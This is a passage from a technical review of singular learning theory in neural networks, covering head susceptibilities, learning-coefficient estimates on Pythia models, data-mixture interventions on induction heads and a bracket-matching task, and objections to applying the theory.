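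They measured susceptibilities, which describe how a component responds to a small shift in the training data. For a head $C$ and a token $y$ that follows the context $x$, the susceptibility is

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\left(\phi_C,\; \ell_{xy} - L\right).$$

Here $\phi_C$ is the rise in the overall loss when only the weights of $C$ vary, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that one token, and the covariance is over weights sampled near $w^*$. Once each head's average is subtracted, a negative value means that changes to the head that hurt the model overall also tend to make this token less likely. Baker and colleagues take a negative value as a sign that the head helps to predict the token, and a positive value as a sign that it suppresses the token.

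They used principal component analysis, with 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets, to find which heads respond together. The first pattern was nearly uniform across heads and followed word boundaries. It accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. The next pattern separated the induction circuit, a group of heads that continue sequences seen earlier in the text, from the other heads. The same separation appeared in four independently trained models. A third pattern had some connection with closing brackets, but it was less clear.

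The induction pattern explained only 1.83% of the variance in the first layer and 0.39% in the second, so the signal is small, though repeatable. Earlier work had found this circuit by switching off heads. The new method recovered it without using prior knowledge of which heads to look for, which is good evidence that correlated responses to perturbation reflect structure in at least one real network. The method is coarser than the Turing machine analysis. For a Turing machine, a first derivative counts single misreadings of one code entry, while a susceptibility averages over many simultaneous changes to a whole head and does not show how the head affects the token.

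For Turing machines, a degenerate program is also in some sense a simple one. For instance, unused entries in a code tend to lower $\lambda$, and they mean that a shorter program could do the same thing. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar connection between degeneracy and simplicity for statistical models in general. In its setup, a sender transmits a description of a model and then the data, encoded using that model. A more precise description takes more bits but reduces the number needed for the data. With $n$ examples, the total number of bits is smallest when the error is about $1/n$.

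Their code gives shorter descriptions to models that occupy more of the parameter space at that precision. As in the free energy formula, this volume gives a cost of about $\lambda \log n$. They prove that a code exists whose total excess length is

$$R_n = \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1),$$

where $m$, the multiplicity, is a secondary measure of the singularity's shape. The theorem assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces the true distribution exactly, which is unlikely for natural text.

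Urdshals and colleagues then compressed models with up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models with saved training checkpoints. Models with a larger $\hat\lambda$ tolerated less compression before their loss crossed a threshold. When they compressed the models by storing each weight with fewer bits, the relation was linear over a large fraction of training. They present this as an independent check on $\hat\lambda$ at sizes where its true value is unknown. Some agreement was expected, though, because rounding the weights and sampling near them both test how fast the loss rises as the weights move. The result supports $\hat\lambda$ as a measure of how precisely a network's weights must be specified, but it does not identify the algorithm they implement.

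Wang and Murfet tried to use the geometry to control what a network learns. If $\chi$ is a matrix of susceptibilities, a small change $dh$ in the data mixture changes the measured structure by $d\mu = \chi\,dh$. They run this backwards, choosing a target $d\mu$ and calculating the smallest change in the data that should produce it:

$$dh = \chi^{\dagger} d\mu,$$

where $\chi^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $\chi$. In one experiment they changed the training weight of the tokens most associated with the induction circuit, and trained four models for each setting. Removing those tokens almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Giving them four times the usual weight made the heads form earlier, and the models often had three of them, where ordinary training typically produced one. This is less surprising than it sounds, since a model learns induction from repeated sequences and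 the first intervention removed the strongest examples.

Their other experiment is closer to the alignment problem. They trained transformers to judge whether strings of parentheses were correctly nested. The training set left out strings such as `))((`, which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in an invalid order. Two rules therefore fit the training data perfectly: Nested, which checks the order, and Equal-Count, which only compares the totals. Only Nested rejects the omitted strings, so testing a model on them shows which rule it has learned.

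Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 such models to find training strings that affected the two solutions differently. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for an extra pair of closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings have two brackets too many of one kind, and closing brackets tend to run ahead of opening ones along the way. They generated more of each type and trained 100 new models on each dataset:

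| Training data | Change in $\hat\lambda$ | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | rises for Nested, hardly changes for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | falls for both, much more for Nested | 0.497 |

In the "almost nested" condition, all 100 models learned Equal-Count, as predicted. The "almost equal" strings were predicted to raise $\hat\lambda$ for Equal-Count, but they lowered it for both rules. They still shifted the balance towards Nested, so the training outcome matched the prediction even though the mechanism did not. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear approximation.

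This is the closest neural network counterpart to a pair of Turing machines that agree on every input considered but have different learning coefficients. The added strings could change which rule a model learned even though both rules classify them identically. But adding strings also changes the training gradients, so the experiment does not establish that $\lambda$ caused the shift.

### Objections to applying the theory to networks

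The most obvious objection is that networks learn by gradient descent, while Watanabe's results concern Bayesian posteriors. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that a correspondence between the two is a hypothesis, with some theoretical and empirical support. Baker and colleagues do not need this correspondence, because they study finished networks and use sampling only to probe the loss around the trained weights. The correspondence is essential, however, for predicting which solution training will reach. In the bracket task, the share of models that learn each rule depends partly on how the weights are initialised, which has no counterpart in Bayes' rule.

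$\hat\lambda$ may also fail to measure what it should in large models. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested this in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, using a version of Pythia with a billion parameters. Under standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When the tether to the trained weights was strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflected only the tether. They therefore restricted their samples to a region where the predictions hardly change.

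They also needed an independent account of the model's structure for comparison, so they removed and altered components to identify a circuit of 26 that predicts closing brackets. At the end of training, ranking the model's 144 components by $\hat\lambda$ gave roughly the same order as ranking them by the damage done by removing each one, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text the correlation was only 0.16, though they had identified the circuit on artificial strings.

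The results over the course of training are harder to interpret. Changes in a component's total curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its causal importance, but replacing each component's own importance with the median across the model lowered the figure only to 0.50. Most of the match therefore comes from a trend that the whole network shares, which does little to help locate a particular mechanism.

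Ji and colleagues also found no gap between curved and flat directions in Pythia, so the count of constrained directions kept growing as they sampled at larger $\beta$. Comparing values of $\hat\lambda$ obtained with the same settings is therefore safer than treating one as an absolute measure of complexity. Ordinary curvature also accounted for nearly all of the estimate inside the restricted region. At one representative setting, the fourth-order correction was 0.032% of the estimate. This is awkward for singular learning theory, because its main advantage over older methods is that it handles points where curvature is not enough.

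Higher-order effects seem to matter when components are redundant. In a Turing machine, these effects reflect combinations of misreadings. In Pythia, the eight heads of the first layer are redundant, and removing them together does far more damage than would be expected from removing each one separately. The sum of their curvatures was almost uncorrelated with this joint damage over training (0.03). Ji and colleagues then measured how pairs of components interact beyond ordinary curvature. These interactions had correlations of 0.14 to 0.16 with the extra damage from removing both components, compared with 0.05 for control pairs. So far, this is only a weak counterpart to the effect of double errors in a Turing machine.

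The remaining objection is that a low $\lambda$ need not mean a simple function. In the model $y = w^3x$ plus noise, if the true slope is 0, the excess loss is proportional to $w^6$ and $\lambda = 1/6$, while for any other slope $\lambda = 1/2$. Rewriting the model as $y = (5 + w^3)x$ plus noise changes only how the parameter encodes the same set of lines, but now a slope of 5 has the low learning coefficient.

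A critic on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, challenged singular learning theory with a 15-parameter model that learns polynomials of degree four. Murfet replied that many parameter settings encode the zero function and many encode the rival function, so it was not obvious which function had the lower learning coefficient. His reply is a fair answer to the example, but it does not refute the critic's general point.

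Urdshals and colleagues accept a version of it, since they designed their code to favour hypotheses that are simple according to the model's own bias. The Turing machine work depends in the same way on the choice of universal machine. So for a network, $\lambda$ measures simplicity relative to an architecture, and only experiments can show whether the rules that developers want have low values in transformers. In the bracket task, most models trained on the original data learned Equal-Count, the rule that gives wrong answers on the omitted strings.
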